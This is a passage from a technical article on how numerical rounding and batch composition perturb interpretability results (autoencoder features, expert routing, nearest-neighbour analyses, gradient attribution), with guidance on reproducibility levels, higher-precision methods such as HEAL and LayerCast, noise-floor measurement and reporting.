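In both designs, a feature near the cutoff can jump from zero to a substantial coefficient after a tiny change in its input. An ordinary ReLU has its threshold at zero, so a feature that just crosses it has a coefficient close to zero. The crossing changes the list of active features but hardly changes the reconstructed activation.

We can estimate how many features bf16 noise switches on or off in the same way as a probe's flip rate. This estimate uses assumed inputs and was not measured on an autoencoder. Suppose a Llama activation has length 100 and a new batch size moves it by 1.3, close to what Khatri found. If the noise points in a random direction, it shifts each feature's number by about 1.3/64, or 0.02. Suppose also that the 64th largest number is 2, and that 20 features have numbers between 1.8 and 2.2.

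There are then 50 features per unit near the cutoff. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and there are ρ features per unit, the expected number that fall below the cutoff is about 0.4ρσ, and as many rise above it. Here that is 0.4 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.4, so on average 0.4 of the 64 active features would be replaced per token, and about a third of tokens would have at least one change. In fp16, where the noise is an eighth as large, about one token in 20 would have a change.

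These inputs are uncertain. If the values for all 16,384 features followed a normal distribution, about 100 would lie within 10 percent of the cutoff, and about two active features per token would change. Noise concentrated in the directions in which texts differ most would also increase the number of changes. Researchers can replace these guesses by counting the features near the cutoff in their own data, or measure the changes directly by encoding the same texts at two batch sizes.

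Even so, the estimate suggests why features are more exposed than a probe. A probe has one threshold per text, and Khatri found that 0.14 percent of verdicts flipped when the batch size changed in bf16. A dictionary selects among thousands of features at every token. Strongly active features should mostly stay selected, so examples chosen for their high activation are unlikely to change. Counts of how often a feature fires are more sensitive. So are lists of features that appear in one condition but not another, which can include features that differ only because of rounding.

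When noise switches one feature for another, it also changes the reconstruction by far more than the size of the noise. In the example, a shift of 0.02 adds a feature with a coefficient of 2 and removes another. If the two features' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the reconstruction moves by about 2.8. An experiment that replaces the model's activation with the reconstruction passes this larger change on to later layers.

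Rounding can also disrupt cancellation inside the autoencoder. In models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that TopK autoencoders often rebuild the dominant direction from several features that point only partly along it. The features' components in other directions cancel. Suppose four such features have coefficients near 790. Near 790, bf16 values are 4 apart, so storing the coefficients in bf16 can change each by up to 2, and the other components no longer cancel exactly. If each feature has a squared cosine of 0.1 with the dominant direction, the leftover error would have a length of about 2.2. That is tiny compared with the activation's component along the dominant direction, but it could matter for the much smaller remainder, which holds most of the content.

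Rounding is a minor source of instability compared with retraining. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that about 70 percent of features differ between autoencoders trained on the same model and data with different seeds. The two effects differ in kind, however, because rounding leaves the dictionary fixed and changes which of its features are active.

### Expert routing

The router in a mixture-of-experts model applies a similar cutoff. In Mixtral, each layer has eight experts, and the router sends each token to the two with the highest scores. If the second and third scores are almost equal, rounding can change which expert processes the token. This can happen even if no expert has a capacity limit and the other texts in the batch affect only the order of summation.

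An expert in a near-tie for second place can still contribute much of the update. Suppose the scores are 2.00, 1.51 and 1.50, and the router applies a softmax to the top two, giving those experts weights of 62 and 38 percent. If noise swaps the second and third experts, a different expert supplies the 38 percent. If the outputs of the two swapped experts are perpendicular and each has length 10, the update changes by about 5.4, however small the noise was.

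A token passes through many routers, so rare changes of expert add up. For illustration, if noise changed an expert in 1 percent of cases at each of 32 layers, independently, about 28 percent of tokens would go through at least one different expert. The true rate depends on how often the scores are nearly tied, and a researcher can measure it by saving the chosen experts in two runs and comparing them.

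The TransformerLens documentation page *Special Cases* warns that expert selection can greatly amplify small errors. In tests on Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the logits, relative to the default version of the model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These tests compared two implementations rather than two batch sizes. The standard deviation also doesn't show how often the selected experts changed, because it can stay small when a few large errors are mixed with many tiny ones.

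The page recommends using a more precise number format or leaving the weights as they are. TransformerLens's older interface can rewrite a model's weights into a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyze, but the rewritten weights round differently. The library has since deprecated that interface, and its replacement keeps the original weights by default.

A routing change can disappear in an average over tokens, or look too important in results from a single prompt. For example, a small patch on one prompt might swap an expert in a later layer and produce a large effect. The effect is real for that run, but a slightly different batch might have caused the same swap without any patch.

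### Nearest neighbors

Some analyses classify a text by the labels of the texts with the closest activations, or group texts into clusters. Both compare distances that may be nearly equal. Suppose the fifth-closest text is at a distance of 40.00 and the sixth at 40.01. The activations of both texts and of the one being classified contain rounding noise, and a shift of 0.02 in one distance can swap the order of the fifth and sixth.

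Khatri reports that at the last prompt token, sets of five neighbors were 94.2 percent stable between runs and sets of fifty were 95.9 percent stable. These figures appear to be averages of the overlap he used for ten neighbors, which is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on either list. If so, replacing one of five neighbors gives an overlap of 4/6, or 67 percent. An average of 94.2 percent would then mean that about one text in six had a single neighbor replaced. Replacing one of fifty gives 49/51, or 96 percent, so the average text would have lost about one of its fifty neighbors.

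The smaller set is less stable as a percentage, and each neighbor in it has more influence. In a vote among five neighbors, replacing one can reverse a 3–2 result but not a 4–1 result, so only some of the changed sets would change the verdict. Khatri expects monitors based on neighbors or clusters to be more exposed than his probes, but he did not train one, so how often their verdicts would change is unknown.

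For generated text, the neighbors change much more. At token 20, the average overlap was only 43.5 percent for five neighbors and 50.6 percent for fifty. Much of this change comes from runs that had generated different words. Before clustering activations from generated answers, researchers should check whether the texts match, because an activation may move to another cluster only because the text is different.

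### Gradients computed in batches

Researchers use data attribution to look for the training examples that most influenced a model's behavior. Many methods compute a gradient for each example and compare these gradients. An example's gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that example. Ideally, it would not depend on which other examples are in the batch.

The *Numerical Stability* documentation for Bergson, a data-attribution library, reports that some models give inconsistent gradients for the same example when it is batched with others. It attributes this to PyTorch's optimized attention kernels. With FlashAttention, gradients can vary even between identical runs, because its backward pass uses atomic adds.

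The library's `bergson test_model_configuration` command tests padded and equal-length batches separately. If the gradients change even when all texts have the same length, padding cannot be the only cause. If they change only with padding, the mask and positions need checking too. The command also checks for duplicated markers at the start or end of a text, which change the input itself.

Bergson's diagnostic then tries increasingly strict settings until the gradients agree. The mildest, `--force_math_sdp`, replaces the optimized attention kernels with PyTorch's plain version. The next adds fp32 and TF32 matrix products, and the strictest uses full fp32. Bergson recommends running the diagnostic first because not all models need these settings, and the strictest can be much slower.

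The documentation does not state how large the differences are or how often they change an attribution result. The risk depends on how the researcher uses the scores. An example that scores much higher than the others should stay at the top of the ranking, but examples with nearly equal scores can change places, as nearest neighbors do. A researcher who removes the 100 highest-ranked examples and retrains the model may therefore remove a slightly different set if the batch size changes.

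## What an interpretability pipeline should fix, measure and report

Suppose a researcher removes the 100 training examples with the highest attribution scores, retrains the model and finds that it has lost a certain behavior. A colleague repeats the work at another batch size. Three of the 100 examples are different, but the retrained model loses the behavior again. This is enough to support a claim about the model, but not to show whether one particular example was responsible.

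### Four levels of reproducibility

Two runs can match bit for bit, have activations that match within a stated tolerance, give the same finding for each example, or only support the same overall conclusion.

| Level | What must agree | Work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every stored number | Testing a change to the code, auditing a logged decision exactly |
| Activations within a tolerance | Each activation, up to a stated distance | Sharing activation datasets, checking which model a provider runs |
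| Same verdict per example | Each classification or selection, up to a stated flip rate | Monitors that block single messages, lists of active features, case studies of one prompt |
| Same conclusion | The claim that the study makes | Comparing layers, probes or models over many texts |

A tolerance needs a measure, a limit and the share of texts that must meet that limit, such as "a relative L2 distance below 2 percent for 99 percent of texts at layer 16".

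If all the bits match and the later analysis is deterministic, the verdicts and conclusions match too. Verdicts near a threshold can still differ when values agree only within a tolerance or when average accuracy is the same.

A wrong conclusion can also reproduce. In Zhu's merging study, results from a second model run in bf16 seemed to confirm a pattern that was mostly rounding error.

For a monitor that reads generated text, "the same verdict" can mean the same verdict each time it reads a fixed answer, or the same verdict each time a user sends the same prompt. The second meaning also requires the model to generate the same tokens each time.

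Khatri advises researchers to ignore rounding that changes no decision, to measure changes in generated text under the configuration used in deployment, and to discard activations that the format can't represent. Ignoring rounding is reasonable for probes like his, but it is riskier when studying a small difference between activations or a feature near its cutoff, because a researcher can't know that rounding is harmless there without measuring its effect.

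### Identical bits or bounded error?

If two runs should match exactly, any difference means something has changed. An engineer who rewrites the extraction code can compare checksums of the old and new activations without deciding how large a difference is acceptable. With a tolerance of 1 percent, some bugs would pass the test, such as a missing mask when there are few padding tokens and they receive little attention. Exact matching also simplifies audits, because an auditor who recomputes a logged activation gets either a match or a mismatch, whereas *TOPLOC* first had to measure how much honest runs differ.

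Batch-invariant kernels can produce identical bits on a fixed setup, but they usually run more slowly. Zhu and colleagues object that such methods restrict the software to a few kernels, rule out some newer hardware features and don't carry over to other GPU vendors or generations. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, so a reader with a newer GPU may be unable to reproduce a paper's exact bits. Identical bits also don't show that a result is accurate, which is why Zhu's determinism null didn't detect the rounding error.

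These objections matter less for offline research than for a large service. A test for bugs needs bitwise-identical results only on one machine and only while it runs, and half speed is acceptable for a test on a few hundred texts.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the error only needs to be too small to change the result. They tested this by running models in fp32 but cutting each kernel's output to a chosen number of mantissa bits before passing it to the next kernel. They tried every number from 3 to 22 and counted how many answers to 200 medical exam questions changed. The share of changed answers fell as they kept more bits and was close to zero well before the full 23.

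The HEAL paper describes a threshold below which the error is harmless, but its main results look more gradual. Across five models, adding the last component of HEAL reduced the typical error in the final activation by a factor of 7 to 13, and the share of changed answers by a factor of 7 to 21. With the complete system, only 0.06 to 0.10 percent of answers still changed, so the second range is rough, but the results fit the rule for probes that the flip rate is roughly proportional to the noise. A smaller error makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out, because some examples lie extremely close to a tie.

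A numerical error tolerance that works for scoring exam answers may be too loose for measuring a small difference between activations. Researchers who rely on bounded error therefore have to measure how that error affects each quantity they report.

But the method also works where runs cannot be made bit-identical. Zhu and colleagues tested it on an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, and the size of the error for a given format was nearly the same on all three. Reducing the error also brings each run closer to the exact result, which fixing the order of additions does not do. They read some of the answers that still changed at high precision and found that many came from questions on which the model wavered between options or never reached a clear answer. Such fragile answers are weak evidence about the model, even if every run gives the same one.

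For interpretability, the two approaches work well together. Checking for identical bits is the better way to test whether code still behaves as it did before, and a bound on the error better supports a claim that others will check on different hardware.

### Full fp32, TF32 and plain attention

Converting saved bf16 activations to fp32 recovers nothing, so reducing the error means running the model again in a more precise format.

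Bergson gives timings for the settings its diagnostic recommends. Each run processed 500 documents on an A100. Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters and OLMo-2-1B has about a billion. "Plain attention" means PyTorch's math implementation instead of the optimized kernels.

| Setting | Pythia-160M | Change | OLMo-2-1B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 31.2 s | | 45.5 s | |
| bf16, plain attention | 31.0 s | −0.7% | 53.9 s | +18.4% |
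| fp32 with TF32 products | 26.6 s | −14.7% | 51.3 s | +12.7% |
| fp32 with TF32 products, plain attention | 27.5 s | −11.9% | 54.0 s | +18.8% |
| Full fp32 | 35.4 s | +13.3% | 131.8 s | +189.8% |
| Full fp32, plain attention | 40.6 s | +29.9% | 141.2 s | +210.5% |

For the larger model, full fp32 took almost three times as long as bf16, while fp32 with TF32 matrix products took only 13 percent longer than bf16. Pythia-160M ran faster with TF32 than with bf16, probably because much of the running time of such a small model goes to work other than matrix products. The timings include computing gradients, so they only roughly indicate how long it takes to extract activations.

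Switching to plain attention changes the precision of the computation as well as the order of addition. When the inputs are in bf16, PyTorch by default converts them to fp32, computes attention in fp32 and rounds the result back to bf16. This uses more memory, and the other operations still round to bf16.

TF32 rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications, but the results stay in fp32 between kernels. AMD's MI300 also rounds down when it adds up TF32 products, which gives the results a small negative bias. According to PyTorch's documentation, NVIDIA GPUs don't have this bias. Such a bias wouldn't average out over many texts, so a study that extracts activations on both types of GPU should turn TF32 off.

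### How LayerCast works

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to run a model in fp32 without storing all its weights in fp32. After loading the model, it stores the weights and biases of the linear layers in bf16. When the model reaches one of these layers, LayerCast converts that layer's weights back to fp32 and does the matrix product in fp32, so only one layer's weights take up fp32 space at a time.

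If the released weights are in bf16, LayerCast leaves their values unchanged, because every bf16 number has an exact fp32 equivalent. If they are in fp32, LayerCast rounds them to bf16 once, so it runs a slightly different model, but the same one in every run.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged between configurations, compared with more than 90 percent in bf16. The saving comes from the weights. Keys and values in fp32 still take twice as much memory as in bf16, which matters for long texts.

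With LayerCast, Khatri could probably have kept the GPU fixed when comparing number formats for Llama and Qwen. Their bf16 weights fit on the L4, and LayerCast needs little more memory than those weights take up when texts are 128 tokens long.

LayerCast still does its arithmetic in fp32, which is slow. Yuan and colleagues say that fp32 doubles inference time, but Zhu and colleagues found that LayerCast took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as bf16, depending on the model and GPU. Much of the range comes from the hardware. An H100 does bf16 matrix arithmetic 14.8 times as fast as ordinary fp32, and an MI300X does it 8 times as fast.

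### How HEAL works

HEAL is designed to get nearly fp32 precision from the GPU's fast 16-bit units. It keeps the residual stream in fp32, which adds little time, and treats matrix products and attention separately.

For a matrix product, HEAL splits each fp32 input into two fp16 numbers. Take an input of 1.0004. The nearest fp16 value is 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.0004. HEAL multiplies the remainder by 1,024 and stores the result, about 0.41, as a second fp16 number. If the weight is 3, the GPU computes

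1 × 3 + (0.41 / 1,024) × 3 ≈ 3.0012

which is what the original input would have given. An ordinary fp16 product would have returned 3. The method needs two fast products instead of one slow one. HEAL also rescales the few coordinates that could overflow in fp16.

Memory is the main constraint in attention, so HEAL keeps queries, keys and values at 16 bits but stores them as integers. It divides each group of values by the largest absolute value in the group and maps the result to a whole number between −32,767 and 32,767. If the largest value is 8, adjacent representable values are 0.00024 apart everywhere, while in fp16 those between 4 and 8 are 0.0039 apart, sixteen times as far. Fp16 is finer near zero, but the large values cause most of the squared error. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the integers at least halve this error for 70 percent of the tensors they examined.

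GPUs have no suitable units for multiplying such integers, so the kernel unpacks each one into two fp16 numbers, as in the matrix products. This more than triples the arithmetic in attention. During decode, the GPU spends most of the attention step waiting for data from memory, so the step's time grows by a smaller factor than its arithmetic.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-14B. Times are per generated token, as multiples of the bf16 time. Errors are the square roots of the reported mean squared errors, scaled so that bf16 is 1. The last column gives the share of answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions that differed from an fp32 run on an H100, averaged over three types of GPU.

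| Setting | A100 | H100 | MI300X | Error in final activation | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.03% |
| fp32 residual stream, fp16 matrix products | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1/14 | 1.36% |
| The same with HEAL's attention | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1/30 | 0.92% |
| Complete HEAL | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1/320 | 0.07% |
| LayerCast with TF32 products | 2.40 | 2.75 | 2.31 | 1/10 | 2.11% |
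| LayerCast in full fp32 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 1/2,850 | 0.01% |

Across the models tested, the complete version of HEAL increased the time per token by 70 to 120 percent. For Qwen3-14B, it was slightly faster than LayerCast with TF32 products and changed about a thirtieth as many answers. The simplest version, which keeps the residual stream in fp32 and uses fp16 for matrix products, may interest researchers more. It increased the time by 8 to 14 percent and reduced the error in the final activation by a factor of 14. It requires a model whose values fit into fp16, so Gemma-3-4B would need rescaling.

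These results concern final answers. Two runs can reach the same answer in different words, so the table doesn't show how often a monitor would read the same text.

For a small extraction job, full fp32 is usually the simplest choice. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so running 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion fp32 operations per second, so the job would take under two minutes at full speed and perhaps several minutes in practice.

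### Measuring the noise floor

A small team can measure how much rounding affects its result by doing a few extra runs on a subset of its data. The subset should contain texts from every class and, if possible, extra texts with scores near the threshold.

1. Save the token ids and use them in every run, so that all differences come from the computation.
2. Repeat the original run without changing anything. The activations should match bit for bit. If they don't, find the cause first, because every later comparison would include this variation too.
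3. Change one setting at a time. Shuffle the texts so that different ones share a batch, then use another batch size, then another padded length.
4. Run the subset in fp32 on the same GPU, with TF32 turned off.
5. Check every saved layer and the logits for infinities and NaN.
6. Compute the number that the study reports from each run and compare it with the original.
7. Train the probe again with a second random seed on the original activations.

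The fp32 run is necessary because bf16 runs can share part of their error, as Khatri's Gemma runs seemed to, and shuffling batches can't reveal the shared error. If the fp32 result lies outside the range of the bf16 results, shared error is probably the reason.

The researcher should also check that the fp32 run really uses fp32. For their Triton attention kernel, Zhu and colleagues had to set the `input_precision` argument to `"ieee"` in every matrix product. If a large difference remains in fp32, the cause may be a bug. The fp64 test for masking errors can help find it.

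For the fifth step, PyTorch recommends `torch.isfinite()`. This check should come before principal component analysis or any similar step, because PyTorch's linear algebra functions may return NaN, raise an error or crash when their input contains NaN. The code should also convert activations to fp32 before squaring them to compute distances. A coordinate of 300 is valid in fp16, but its square, 90,000, is too large for the format.

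The noise floor has to be in the same units as the result. A reader can't tell from an average activation distance of 1 percent whether an accuracy difference of half a point is real. If the study compares two conditions, a useful test is to run one condition in two different batch arrangements and analyze the runs as if they were the two conditions. The true difference is zero, so any difference the analysis finds is noise. Using the same arrangement twice would repeat the determinism null, in which the errors cancel.

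Estimating the flip rate by counting flips takes many texts. At Khatri's bf16 rate of 0.14 percent, a test on 1,000 texts has about a one in four chance of finding no flips. Even if it finds none, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. The shift in the probe's score gives a better estimate from the same data because every text contributes to it. For example, if the score moves by 0.03 on average and 5 percent of the texts have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the density of scores at the threshold is about 0.05 per unit. The expected flip rate is then 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15 percent.

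The second seed lets the researcher compare the noise with ordinary variation in training and, as Khatri points out, requires no new model runs. Two seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation, so five or more are better. If a logistic regression trained to convergence gives the same probe for every seed, as it can, the researcher can train it on random resamples of the training texts instead.

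### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains small neural-network probes to detect sycophantic answers and tests them on 2,000 texts. The probe at layer 20 is right 91.40 percent of the time, and the one at layer 12 is right 90.60 percent of the time. The team wants to report that sycophancy is easier to detect at layer 20. The test set is small, so the team uses all of it for the extra runs.

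| Run | Layer 20 verdicts that change | Accuracy, layer 20 | Accuracy, layer 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (bf16, batch size 16, padded to 256 tokens) | | 91.40% | 90.60% | 0.80 points |
| Exact repeat | 0 | 91.40% | 90.60% | 0.80 |
| Shuffled batches | 7 | 91.45% | 90.60% | 0.85 |
| Batch size 4 | 8 | 91.40% | 90.70% | 0.70 |
| Padded to 320 tokens | 6 | 91.30% | 90.55% | 0.75 |
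| fp32 | 5 | 91.35% | 90.65% | 0.70 |
| Second probe seed | 63 | 91.05% | 91.15% | −0.10 |

Changing the batches, padding or number format shifted the difference between the layers by at most 0.10 points, so rounding can't explain a difference of 0.80 points. But retraining the probes shifted it by 0.90 points and reversed its sign, so the team doesn't yet have evidence that layer 20 is better. It should train more probes before comparing the layers.

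The size of the test set also limits the precision of the comparison. If one probe is right and the other wrong on 8 percent of the 2,000 test texts, the standard deviation of the difference in accuracy is √(0.08/2,000), or about 0.63 percentage points. This uncertainty shrinks with more test texts but not with more seeds.

If the team wants to use the layer 20 probe as a monitor, it should report that a new batch size changed the probe's classification of 8 of 2,000 texts, or 0.4 percent, even though accuracy stayed the same. It should also report how many of those eight texts were sycophantic.

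The team also measures how far a system prompt moves the activation of a single question, and finds a shift of 1.2 percent of the activation's length. When it processes the question twice with the same system prompt but in different batches, the two activations differ by 1.0 percent. If the noise is perpendicular to the true shift, the true shift is √(1.2² − 1.0²), or about 0.66 percent, close to the 0.67 percent the team measures in fp32. Noise therefore makes up about 69 percent of the squared length of the original result, and the team should report the fp32 value.

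### What to report

Most of the necessary information fits into a short paragraph or table in an appendix.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model revision | A repository can change its weights, tokenizer or configuration without changing the model's name. |
| Formats for weights, computation and storage | These can all differ. LayerCast stores weights in bf16 and computes in fp32, and an fp32 file can contain bf16 values. |
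| TF32 setting | An fp32 run may read only 10 mantissa bits of each input. |
| Attention backend | Different kernels add in different orders and round at different points. |
| GPU type and number | Both can change the kernels and how the software combines their results. |
| Library versions | A new version can choose different kernels or defaults. |
| Batch size and order of texts | These determine the shape of each batch, including a smaller one at the end. |
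| Padding side and padded length | The side affects positions and token selection, and the length affects the batch shape. |
| Token ids | The same text can correspond to several token sequences. |
| Saved during decoding or re-encoded | The two methods group the additions differently, and re-encoding can use a fixed configuration. |

Yuan and colleagues give some evidence for including the hardware and batch size. In their bf16 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probability of the chosen token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on an A100 than on an L40S. It also varied more with smaller batches. They suggest reasons for these patterns but don't test them, and another model or kernel might behave differently.

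Describing a setting's effect is better than giving only the flag's name. PyTorch plans to deprecate `allow_tf32` in favor of `fp32_precision`, so "TF32 off for matrix products and convolutions" will remain clear for longer. "bf16" alone does not specify whether the software kept the residual stream in bf16 or only the weights.

Saving the token ids lets other researchers recompute the activations, including at layers that the original study didn't save. The ids for 10,000 texts of 128 tokens take up about 5 MB at four bytes per id, while the bf16 activations of those tokens at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 10.5 GB.

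Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for studies that generate one greedy answer per question. Studies with enough compute for repeated random sampling should report average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. Repeated sampling doesn't make any single answer reproducible, so it suits claims about averages better than case studies.

### A recent reproducibility appendix

Bajwa and Poesio's October 2026 paper on probing and steering includes an appendix on what should stay the same when repeating the work. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 8-bit on one RTX 5090 and list exact versions of PyTorch and three other libraries. They also fix their dataset versions and provide checksums for some of the files.

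They also give each random step its own seed, so running a notebook's cells in another order doesn't change how the data are split. They avoid Python's built-in `hash()` when assigning examples to cross-validation groups, because its output can change whenever the program restarts.

Bajwa and Poesio also note in the appendix that the language model grading the steered answers can give slightly different scores each time. On another GPU, the last digits of the results may change, and a single different token can alter the rest of a steered answer. They expect the main results to stay within their confidence intervals and the selected layers to stay the same. In the terms used here, they expect the same conclusion on other hardware and usually identical results on their own GPU. They ran everything on one GPU, so they haven't tested the expectation about other hardware.

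Their choice of layer for deception looks fragile. They use the earliest layer with the highest cross-validation AUROC, but layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000, and every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. If rounding swapped the scores of one honest and one deceptive example at layer 12, the rule could select layer 13 instead. The finding that deception is easy to read in the early-to-middle layers would still hold, but the published probes would come from a different layer.

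The paper doesn't state the model revision, the batch size used for extraction, the padding side and length, or the attention backend. It describes the number format only as "8-bit", without giving the format of the remaining computation or the saved activations. Some of this may be in the published code, but readers shouldn't have to reconstruct it. The batch could matter more in 8-bit than in bf16 if the software uses all the texts in the batch to choose a scale or select unusually large coordinates.

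The appendix also gives no noise floor. Repeating the extraction at a second batch size would show whether the layer choices hold and how many individual scores change order. The smallest test set has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, which form 729 honest-deceptive pairs, so a single swapped pair changes the AUROC by 0.0014, enough to change the last of the three decimals the paper reports.
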